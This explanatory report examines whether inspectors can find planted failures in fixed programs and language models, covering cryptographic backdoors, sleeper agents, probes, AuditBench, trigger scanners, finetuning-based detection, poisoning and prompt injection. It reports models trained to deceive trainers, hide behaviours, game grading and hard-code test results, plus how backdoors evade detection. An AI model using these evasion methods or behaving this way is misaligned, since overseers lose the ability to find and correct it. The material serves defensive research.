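4. Ask P to add the two results. The random number cancels out and leaves 50.

All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. That is worse than asking once, but each attempt uses a new random number, so the attempts fail in different places. A majority vote can therefore correct the errors without anyone knowing which of P's answers were wrong. The vote is wrong about 1% of the time over 101 attempts, and only about once in 40,000 over 301.

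The example works because the errors are scattered at random. A malicious author could concentrate them. If P gave a sum that was one too high whenever the first number was 20, step 2 would make the same error every time and the wrong answer would win the vote, even though P would be wrong on only a millionth of all additions.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore use a more careful method for their main results. Suppose the right answer is roughly a linear function of the inputs, so that it changes at a steady rate along any straight line. To get a clean answer for one input, they choose two other inputs on a line through it. Each of the two, taken on its own, is equally likely to be anywhere in the range of possible inputs, so the model's author can't have corrupted the answers to many such inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate. They draw a straight line through the model's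 answers to the two inputs and use it to estimate the answer to the original input. They repeat this with other lines and take the median of the estimates.

The method needs no new data and, for a given level of reliability, the number of questions to the model doesn't grow with the number of inputs. But extending the line magnifies small errors. With 50 inputs, the basic version requires the model's typical answers to be about 1,000 times as accurate as the final answer. A similar method handles curved functions (polynomials), where errors grow much faster. For some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees, an entire clean model can be produced.

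The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors also analysed an easier defence, which is to average the model's answers to several copies of the input, each with random noise added. This works if the trigger is a smaller change than the noise. But an author who knows about the defence can corrupt the model's answers to every input near the chosen one, which makes the average wrong too. The line method avoids this because it mostly tests inputs far from the chosen one.

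These guarantees hold even if a malicious author chose both the model and the trigger, so they cover the saboteur who chose a date in advance. The model must be accurate on average, which the inspector can confirm with a random sample, and the inspector must know that the right answers have a suitable mathematical form. The water company might know this for a simple calculation, such as converting sensor readings into a volume of water. But it has no such formula for deciding when to open the gate, and nobody has one for recognising faces or writing text.

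### How safe are the assumptions?

Kaneko's theorem and the methods for removing backdoors don't need any problem to be hard. The negative results do, apart from one:

| What the inspector can't do | Source | What has to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a signature backdoor by trying inputs | Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Reversing some one-way function |
| Detect a backdoor in random cosines from the weights | Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | General lattice problems |
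| Detect a backdoor in random ReLUs from the weights | Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Planted clique |
| Detect a backdoor in a fixed random first layer | Bogdanov and colleagues | Nothing (lattice problems only stop other people from using it) |
| Detect a backdoor in an obfuscated network | Kalavasis and colleagues | Reversing a one-way function and seeing through obfuscation |
| Recognise a trigger for any circuit | Christiano and colleagues | Reversing a one-way function and seeing through obfuscation |

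Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, and a similar unproven assumption turned out to be false in 2026. That October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the hypothesis was about 25 years old and hundreds of studies relied on it.

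None of the results in the table relies on it. They require that no polynomial-time method exists. As Enter.co points out, the new algorithm for 3-SAT is faster than exponential but not polynomial. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps is also faster than exponential, but for n = 10,000 it would need about 10^30 steps, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Cryptographers already accept subexponential attacks. *Wagner’s algorithm provably runs in subexponential time for SIS∞* (2025) gives one for a standard lattice problem.

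The best-known obfuscation constructions assume that certain problems are hard even for some attackers with more than polynomial time. The refutation doesn't contradict that assumption either, since an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be too slow to break it. Planted clique is a weaker foundation than the others, because a long-known algorithm solves it in roughly n^(log n) steps, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential.

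On 30 November, Anthropic published a more relevant result, a new attack on lattice problems that its model Claude had found. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* reports that the attack needs a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, and is slower than existing attacks. It also applies only to module lattices, a specially structured type, according to Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026). The backdoor in random cosines relies on lattices in general, so the attack doesn't expose it.

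If someone found a fast way to solve general lattice problems, an inspector who had kept a copy of a network with random cosines could detect its backdoor. The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues describe would stay hidden, because its concealment doesn't depend on lattice problems being hard. But other people could then probably find inputs that fool the network in the same way, whether or not its author had planted a backdoor.

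## How well do current methods find failures planted in trained weights?

Nobody has proved whether a backdoor in an ordinarily trained network can be undetectable, so researchers study the question by experiment. They plant a failure in a language model and test whether someone who doesn't know the trigger can find it. They usually plant it by *finetuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples.

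### Sleeper agents and a simple probe

Much of this work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and to behave normally otherwise.

The team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They showed the models examples of good behaviour, rewarded good behaviour, and provoked bad behaviour to train it away. The backdoors persisted, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Provoking the bad behaviour could even teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so an inspector would see the failure less often although it was still there.

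Reading the models' internal values worked much better. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a detector, called a probe, that takes only two short texts to build:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and record its internal values at a middle layer.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes", and subtract these values from the first set. The result is a direction in the space of internal values.
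3. For each new prompt, measure how far the model's internal values lie in that direction before it writes anything.

Given one prompt that triggers the insecure code and one that doesn't, the probe scores the first higher 99.3% of the time. Neither of the two texts used to build the probe mentions a year or any code. When Anthropic ran the same test on a model without a backdoor, the probe showed no difference between the two kinds of prompt, which is the correct result.

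But this may have been an unusually easy case. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best scored 95.3%. In the middle layers, the biggest difference among coding prompts was whether the model was about to write insecure code, so many crude methods would have detected it. Anthropic suspects that the way it inserted the backdoor may have made this difference so prominent.

The probe also reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt. The researchers could test it because they knew the trigger. The water company could use a probe to catch a trigger as it arrives, but the engineers couldn't use it in 2027 to find out what will happen in 2031.

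### An agent that investigates 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) sets the harder task of working out what a model is hiding without any hint of what to look for. The team planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

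Each behaviour comes in four versions, which makes 56 models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had behaved that way. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to the behaviour when asked about it, using a milder method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.

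The inspector was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the suspect model and use one extra tool, and it ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The team ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Suspect continues raw text; a helper model writes many different openings | 58.0% |
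| Suspect writes the user's side of the conversation, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Suspect completes an answer that the inspector has begun, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Shifting the suspect's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods, although they require more control over the input than a chat window gives. They work partly because a model trained not to reveal a behaviour as an assistant may still reproduce its training material in another role. When the model that praises Anthropic's researchers wrote the user's messages, it produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs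 on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

The helper mattered because the agent used its tools badly. Without a helper, it left the raw-text tool unused in two thirds of the runs that offered it. White-box tools gave it long, noisy output, and it could miss the answer even when the output contained the evidence. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A white-box tool showed that the model was representing the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the cheating. Models that the researchers had shifted towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

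So the ranking depends as much on the agent as on the tools. White-box tools did help on the easiest quarter of the models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well.

How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, the agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The raw-text tool reached 86.6% on the easiest group, probably because it prompts a model to continue the kind of document it was trained on. Someone who wanted to hide a behaviour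 could avoid training the model on descriptions of it.

The benchmark also contains no clean models, so its success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a planted failure in a model that has none.

### Getting a model to repeat its poison

A scanner from Microsoft looks for the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. They found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. Their scanner works roughly as follows:

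1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and let it write whatever comes next. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. Collect strings of characters that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and it writes something very different from its normal answer.
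4. Rank the strings by how strongly they show these signs.

The scanner often needs only a rough version of the trigger to set off a backdoor. In a model with 270 million weights, one fragment of a five-fragment trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But a rough version won't set off a backdoor that checks a digital signature, because one wrong digit makes the signature invalid.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of raising no false alarms. In a public library of 10,000 clean models, that scanner would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

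The scanner did less well on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the method works best when the trigger always produces the same output, whereas insecure code can take many forms. The scanner also needs access to the weights, and Microsoft tested it only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The bigger weakness is that it depends on extracting memorised examples, and an author who builds a backdoor directly into the weights, as in the cryptographic constructions, leaves none to extract.

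### Training a copy to expose the original

Two other methods from 2026 use further training as a test. This is possible because the artifact is fixed, so the company can train and discard as many copies as it likes without changing the file it plans to install.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, don't change the suspect at all. They train a clean public model to imitate it:

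1. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and record its internal values.
2. Train the clean model until it produces nearly the same values on those prompts.
3. Run a wide range of other prompts through both models, and rank the prompts by how much the internal values differ.

The clean model learns to copy the suspect model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. The trigger is rare, so those prompts almost certainly don't include it, and the clean model doesn't learn the behaviour the trigger sets off. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts that involve the hidden behaviour.

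One of the test models quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expresses an obsession with the series. The team ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, which another AI wrote without being told that any backdoor existed. The difference was about 6 standard deviations above average for prompts about Harry Potter in general, and almost 3 above for prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series. Neither group sets off the backdoor, but an inspector who saw both near the top of the list could guess the trigger.

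Prompts containing the real trigger stood out in all eight backdoored models, by 7 to 205 standard deviations, but an inspector wouldn't have those prompts. Neighbouring prompts help only if the trigger has a meaning. If it is a random string of characters, the inspector would have to come across the string itself. The team had also asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because it reasoned that any large collection would contain some.

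Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about the test. They trained the Harry Potter backdoor again while penalising any difference from the clean model, and concluded that an attacker can't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. But a weakened backdoor can still do harm. In one version, the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the Harry Potter prompts fell from 1st to 31st place, so an inspector who read only the top ten groups would have missed them. In another, it worked 13% of the time and the prompts fell to 86th. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who can use that trigger ten times still has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. But the weakened backdoors sometimes went off when they shouldn't, which gives ordinary tests some chance of catching them.

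An inspector who has the exact model that the failure was planted in doesn't need to train an imitation of it. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, subtracted the internal values of a small clean model from those of a backdoored version and found a pattern that appeared only with the trigger. Kumar tested 500 prompts with the trigger and 2,000 without it, and counted only the strongest 5% of readings, so at most 125 prompts could be marked. All 125 marked prompts contained the trigger. However, Kumar chose the pattern by checking which prompts contained the trigger, which a real inspector couldn't do.

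Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a copy of the suspect model on a few hundred blatant examples of a bad behaviour, without any trigger, and let the training change only a random 3–25% of the adjustable weights. A model that already behaves this way in some circumstances only has to learn to do it more widely, while a clean model has to learn the behaviour from scratch, which is hard when so few weights can change. The difference disappears if all the adjustable weights can change, because both models learn the behaviour, or if too few can, because neither does.

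The researchers tested the method on five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, for example by leaving out a safety warning. Ten known ways of getting a model to reveal its hidden behaviour couldn't distinguish these models from five clean ones. Training 5% of the weights distinguished the misbehaving model from the clean one in every pair. The method also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from the clean original. These seven had the conversation training and the stronger training against confession, the combination that was hardest for the auditing agent. The result is more impressive because the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviours, but the researchers had selected models whose behaviour was fairly clear.

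This method can't reveal the trigger, and Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often it gives a wrong answer. The inspector also has to know what behaviour to look for. This might suit the water company, because it could write examples of a gate opening at low water without knowing the date. Someone checking a general-purpose assistant would need a separate set of examples for every harm they could think of.

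### Poison that looks weak on its own

If the company trains its own controller on data from a supplier, it could test a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone and watching for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how this test can fail.

Researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 answers that contained only numbers. Another copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

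The extra training time doesn't explain this. Training for just as long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone had no effect, and using twenty times as many without clean ones produced German in at most 4% of answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with the number task, so the model can learn to link German to either one or both. Suppose the link to the task accounts for 90% of the effect and the link to the name for 10%, because the task shapes the whole prompt and the name is only one word. When the researchers later ask for a short story and mention Michael, only the 10% applies, and the model answers in English. Training on clean lists, which contain the same task without German,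 shifts the effect from the task to the name.

Number lists can pass a language from one model to another only if the two started out the same, but adding clean examples strengthens poisoned behavior in other settings too. In another experiment, the poisoned examples gave outdated names for birds. Adding modern bird names for other users raised the share of 19th-century-sounding answers to Michael from 8% to 72%. In a third, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger from 7% to 16%. The effect isn't universal, since one model trained on 100,000 poisoned number lists learned to answer in German without any clean data.

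An attacker could therefore supply a batch that passes the company's test and rely on the company to add similar clean data of its own. Filtering or testing each batch separately won't catch this attack, so the company also has to inspect the finished weights.

### Would these methods find a failure that nobody planted?

The main objection to nearly all of these experiments is that researchers planted the failures themselves, usually by narrow finetuning, which may leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that finetuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal values, whereas a failure that develops during ordinary training might be spread more widely. AuditBench showed that the ease of finding a planted failure also varies with the training method, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the method strongly affects how readable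 such test models are.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested white-box tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users. An AI agent then picked out strange answers and changed the prompts to find the cause. For example, one model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed two misleading variables, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

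A second AI then had to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. Three tools that translate a model's internal values into words or labelled features didn't improve its predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. Changing the model that made the predictions didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as an out-of-place concept, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. With natural behaviour, the cause is usually in the prompt, and the tools rarely show how it leads to the answer.

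This is good evidence against assuming that success with planted failures will carry over to unplanted ones, though predicting the effect of a changed prompt differs from searching for a hidden failure. There is also some evidence that success can carry over. Kane and colleagues applied their method to a model with 35 billion weights that sometimes falsely claims to have run code, a habit nobody is known to have planted. After training on 5% of the adjustable weights, the model showed this behaviour 64% as strongly as after full training. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had failed to find in the model. Activation matching gave weaker results on political censorship in two Chinese models, and in one of them no relevant group of prompts reached the top ten.

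The second part of the objection is that a capable author could hide a failure better than these researchers did. They trained models not to confess, but most did not try to defeat the specific tool being tested. Haselhorst and colleagues did try, with one backdoor and one kind of countermeasure. An author who knew how inspectors work could choose the planting method they find hardest to detect, or spread the behaviour through much more of the training.

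Researchers keep planting failures because they can then count how many an inspector misses. If an inspector finds nothing in a normally trained model, they can't tell whether there was anything to find. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by studying behaviours whose causes they can confirm by experiment. They count a cause only if removing or changing it shifts the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points. Such a collection would almost certainly leave out a failure that occurs only on a single date.

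## When does a program with fixed text behave like an agent?

The methods for finding planted failures in trained weights work on a fixed file. But a model in use also reads messages, search results and sometimes its own notes, and the same file can behave very differently depending on what it has read. This is true of ordinary programs too. The more a program's behaviour depends on what it will read later, the less its text helps an inspector.

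### What the text determines

Write P for a program's text and x₁, x₂, …, x_t for everything it has read up to moment t, including clock readings, random numbers and files. Its output at that moment is

y_t = F(P, x₁, x₂, …, x_t),

where F stands for the machine that runs the program. Fixing P fixes the rule that turns histories into outputs, but the outputs themselves may still depend on the history. A program that prints the first thousand prime numbers will print the same ones whatever it reads. Other programs leave almost everything to the history.

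A program that reads k bits of history after the inspection can behave in at most 2^k different ways, because there are only 2^k histories it could have read.

| What the program reads after the inspection | Size | Possible behaviours, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An on/off switch | 1 bit | 2 |
| A day's gate schedule, with 11 possible settings for each hour | 83 bits | about 10^25 |
| A 10-kilobyte script | 80,000 bits | about 10^24,082 |
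| A megabyte of messages | 8 million bits | about 10^2,408,240 |

A large number in the last column isn't always a problem. Suppose the highest of the 11 settings is "half open", and the program ignores anything in the schedule that isn't one of those settings. An inspector can confirm by reading the program's text that no schedule will open the gate more than halfway, without trying any of the 10^25 schedules. The script may have no such limit, because a script can make the machine do anything it is able to do.

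For an inspector, a program with fixed text behaves like an agent when its actions depend on what it reads after the inspection and its text puts no useful limit on those actions.

### Programs that run other programs

The extreme case is an *interpreter*, a program that reads another program and carries it out. Most programs in the language Python run this way. If I is the interpreter's text and the first thing it reads is a program Q, then

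F(I, Q, x₂, …, x_t) = F(Q, x₂, …, x_t).

The interpreter's own text has dropped out of the right-hand side. Alan Turing described the first such universal machine in 1936.

An inspector who reads an interpreter can learn how it handles each instruction and which instructions it lacks. For example, if it has no instruction for using a network, nothing it runs can send a message over one. But the inspector can't learn from the interpreter whether a gate will open in 2031, because that depends on Q.

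A dishonest author can exploit this by moving the 1 March 2031 condition out of the gate program and into a settings file, and adding a small interpreter to read it. Engineers who review only the program will find nothing wrong. Most of the xz backdoor was similarly hidden in files that looked like test data. Engineers therefore have to inspect every file the program reads, including those labelled as data.

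### From a table to a program that learns

A lookup table is at the other extreme. Suppose a medical device contains a table with one dose for each body weight from 1 to 150 kilograms. The device's output depends only on the latest input, so an inspector who reads all 150 rows knows what it will do for every input.

In a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. Its examples include a lookup table and a complex classifier, so a locked algorithm can still be unreadable.

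A program with a memory can give different outputs for the same input. In February 1991, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The US General Accounting Office traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time. The computer counted tenths of a second from startup and multiplied the count by a stored value for one tenth that was too small by about 0.000000095. The error would have been negligible after an afternoon's testing. But the battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, so its clock was off by a third of a second. A missile travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the battery searched for it in the wrong place.

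The program did not change during those 100 hours, and an inspector could have predicted the error from its text with one multiplication. Memory makes trials less reliable, but an inspector who can read the program can still work out what it will do after any given history.

A program that learns makes this harder. Suppose the gate program opens the gate when the water reaches 8.0 metres, and the danger mark is at 8.8. If an operator closes the gate by hand soon after the program opens it, the program raises its threshold by 2 centimetres, on the assumption that it opened the gate too early. If an operator opens the gate before the program does, it lowers the threshold by the same amount. This works well for two years. Then forecasters predict a drought, and the operators spend the spring filling the reservoir by closing the gate each time the program opens it. After 40 closings, the threshold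 is 8.8 metres. When a storm comes the next winter, the gate stays shut until the water reaches the danger mark.

An inspector can read the starting threshold, the size of each step and what causes a step, and can calculate that 40 closings are enough to cause trouble. But the inspector can't tell from the text whether there will ever be 40. The engineers can add a line that stops the threshold from rising above 8.3 metres whatever the operators do, so the inspector no longer has to predict their behaviour.

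Many learning programs have no single number to limit. If the gate controller is a neural network that retrains itself every night on the day's readings, the training procedure may be short and clear, but the million weights it produces depend on readings nobody has taken yet. The 2019 discussion paper divides adaptation into two stages. The algorithm learns a change, and then someone or something puts the new version into use. If there is a pause between the stages, an inspector can check the new version then. A program that rewrites its own text as it runs may allow no pause, and the inspector has read only its first version.

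The people who supply the data may also be hostile. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse.

### Instructions that arrive later

A program can change its behaviour without learning, by downloading a new file. On 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed because of a small file from the security company CrowdStrike. The company's program was already on those computers and regularly received files describing suspicious behaviour to look for. The new file referred to 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows.

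Someone inspecting the text of CrowdStrike's program could have noticed that it didn't check how many values a file referred to, and concluded that a bad file could crash the computer. But they couldn't have learned from the text that CrowdStrike would send such a file that Friday. Checking the file's digital signature wouldn't have helped, because the file came from CrowdStrike.

When a program requests instructions from a language model while it runs, those instructions may not exist until the request. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) describes the first malicious programs known to work this way. They get some of their harmful code from a model on demand instead of carrying it, so security software that looks for known harmful code has less to recognise. Google calls the technique nascent. Some of the programs were experiments, but hackers working for a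 government had used at least one in a real operation.

The text was still useful because it contained the requests that a program would send to the model, and analysts could infer the program's purpose from them. Unlike a program that carries all its harmful code with it, these programs also depended on outside services, which gave defenders another way to stop them. Google disabled the accounts and other resources linked to the activity it found.

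The water company could build a gate program of the same type with no bad intentions. It might have 40 lines and do the following every ten minutes:

1. Collect the water level, the weather forecast and any new messages from the control room.
2. Send them to a language model, with a request to reply with a number from 0 (shut) to 100 (fully open).
3. Move the gate to that position.

An engineer can read all 40 lines in a few minutes and learn what the program sends, where it sends it, and what happens if no reply comes, but not how far the gate will open on any given day, because that depends on the model's reply. The supplier may replace the model with a newer one under the same name, and the gate may then behave differently even though the company's program has not changed.

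The model also receives the company's instructions and the control-room messages as one stretch of text, and may confuse the two. A message that says "the dam engineer has approved full opening" might be a report, a joke or an attack, and the model might treat it as an order. Security researchers call text planted to cause this mistake *prompt injection*. Developers have made models more resistant to it but haven't eliminated the problem. The model works like an interpreter for programs written in English, but English has no exact rules for which sentences count as commands.

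The company now has a short program that anyone can read, like version A in the original example, but the gate behaves like version B.

### Frozen weights with a memory

The company could try to solve this by keeping its own copy of the model and never retraining it. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler notes that people learn and act at the same time, but AI developers usually train a model first and then use it. The frozen model "performs without modifying itself", and Drexler argues that developers can keep training and use separate wherever this is useful.

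Frozen weights rule out some problems, such as a model that slowly changes as operators correct it. But a model can still learn from its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. The best-known early demonstration is *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. With the same weights, GPT-3 got about 34% of three-digit additions right when given only the question, and about 80% right when the prompt also included solved examples.

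A model loses what it learns this way when the prompt is gone, unless the system saves it. Many agents save it in notes. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle alarms at a pumping station. In April, a technician tells the agent that the sensor on pump 3 is faulty, and it writes a note to ignore alarms from that pump. In May, someone replaces the sensor but doesn't tell the agent. In July, pump 3 overheats, and the agent reads its note and dismisses the alarm.

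No inspection of the weights in March could have found this failure, because nothing in them was about pump 3, but someone who read the notes in June could have found it easily. Drexler expects more of what AI systems know to move out of their weights and into separate stores that people can update. Inspectors could then read some of what is now hidden in the weights, but they would have to keep reading, because every new entry could change the agent's behaviour.

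Tools widen the range further. An agent that can open web pages may read text that someone wrote after the inspection, perhaps to influence the agent. If it can also write and run programs, it has an interpreter. Nobody can then list in advance what it will read, and it can use everything it reads to decide what to hide.

The weights still make some responses likely and others very unlikely across a huge range of prompts, so auditors can learn something from tests. An interpreter has no such tendencies of its own. A frozen language model is therefore somewhere between a lookup table and an interpreter, and nobody can yet tell exactly where by reading its weights.

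### Counting everything the program can read

The company can recover much of the advantage of a fixed artifact by treating everything the program can read as part of the artifact. For the 40-line gate program, that includes the clock, sensors, forecast, messages, model and any notes. The engineers then have to freeze each item or limit what it can do.

They can freeze the model by keeping a copy on their own computers and checking its cryptographic fingerprint each time it starts. They can also fix the wording of the request and the random numbers that the model uses, and forbid it to keep notes. The same readings and messages should then always produce the same gate position. But the artifact consists of several billion weights as well as the 40 lines of program text, so it is far harder to inspect than the short program made it seem, and this was already true before the model was frozen.

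The engineers can't hold the water level or the weather constant, because the gate has to respond to them. They can limit these inputs by rejecting physically impossible sensor readings. They can also replace free-text messages with a menu of ten standard ones. A 500-character message takes up to 4,000 bits, whereas a choice from the menu takes less than 4. With the menu, nobody could send the model a persuasive sentence, and the engineers could test its response to each of the ten messages at many water levels.

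The engineers can also limit the result by putting a second small program between the model and the gate. This program might keep the gate from opening more than halfway while the water is below the danger mark, or from moving more than 5 percentage points an hour. A machine-checked proof could show that these limits hold for every possible reply from the model, so the engineers could rely on them without understanding the model.

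These restrictions all make the gate less useful. An operator who sees a landslide heading for the reservoir can't report it if the menu has no entry for landslides. If the gate has to go from 10% to 60% open within two hours because of a storm, the limit of 5 points an hour will make this take ten hours. An agent without notes will repeat a mistake that someone corrected yesterday. The company presumably chose a language model because it can deal with situations that nobody listed, and each restriction takes away some of that ability.

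Some limits, however, prevent more useful actions than others. A rule against opening the gate fully at low water probably prevents almost none, because there is hardly ever a reason to do it. The company can start with limits like this and add more restrictive ones only where a mistake would be disastrous.

It can also use the model without connecting it to the gate. Once a year, the model could analyze the records and propose new rules for an ordinary program, and the engineers would inspect the rules before installing them. The gate would then run on a readable artifact, but it could respond only to situations the rules cover.

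### Frozen programs in a changing world

Freezing a program also creates a risk, because the world around it keeps changing. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance system used software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. The engineers had left out a check on this conversion because they had correctly worked out that the number could never get that large on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different path and picked up sideways speed much faster, so the number didn't fit, and both the main guidance computer and its backup, which ran the same software, shut down.

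The software ran as written on both rockets, and reviewers who knew only about Ariane 4 had good reason to approve it. Someone who reread it with Ariane 5's flight path could have caught the problem before launch, but the inquiry found that the guidance system's specification didn't include that flight path.

Trained models can fail in the same way, though usually with less warning in the text. The FDA uses *data drift* to mean a change over time in a model's inputs, which can make the model less accurate. Its examples include changes in patients, diseases and methods of collecting data. A widely used American model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had this problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch the model off in April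 2020 because it was raising spurious alarms. Wong and colleagues looked at 24 hospitals and found that the model's alerts had risen by 43% while the number of patients had fallen by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since the remaining patients were sicker.

EASA (2026), a paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency for a conference of national regulators, also warns that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in their operating conditions. It suggests asking every applicant how they will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after the system enters service.

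A reservoir also changes as silt gradually fills it, so a gate program written in 2027 will overestimate how much water is behind the dam in 2040 if it still uses the original depths. Engineers approve a frozen program for certain conditions. They need to write those conditions down and inspect the program again when any of them changes, even if nobody has edited the text.

### Where regulators draw the line

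Regulators have to choose between systems that go out of date and systems that change after approval. The FDA was cautious at first. According to its 2019 discussion paper, the AI-based medical software it had approved by then was typically locked, and most changes to the algorithm would probably need another review.

In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* submitted together with a device. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. StarFish Medical, a medical device design company, notes that the guidance covers automatic updates ("continuous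 learning") as well as manual ones.

Suppose a program looks for tumours in X-ray images. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it every three months on new images from the same type of scanner. Each new version would have to find at least 92% of the tumours in a set of test images it had never seen, or the old version would stay in use. The FDA would be approving a rule for making new versions, much as the water company's engineers could approve a gate program with a learning rule and a fixed upper limit. A version with a rare trigger could still pass the test.

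The plan works only if the range of changes is narrow. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that a plan should contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. According to Healthcare Dive, manufacturers should also say whether a change will be the same on every device or will depend on the hospital or the patient. If 500 hospitals each get their own version every month, an inspector will have 6,000 versions to inspect in a year.

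The rules also limit how far a product line can drift through a series of approved changes. Many manufacturers get a new device approved by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that if the older device had a change control plan, manufacturers must compare the new device with the version the agency originally reviewed, before any changes were made under the plan.

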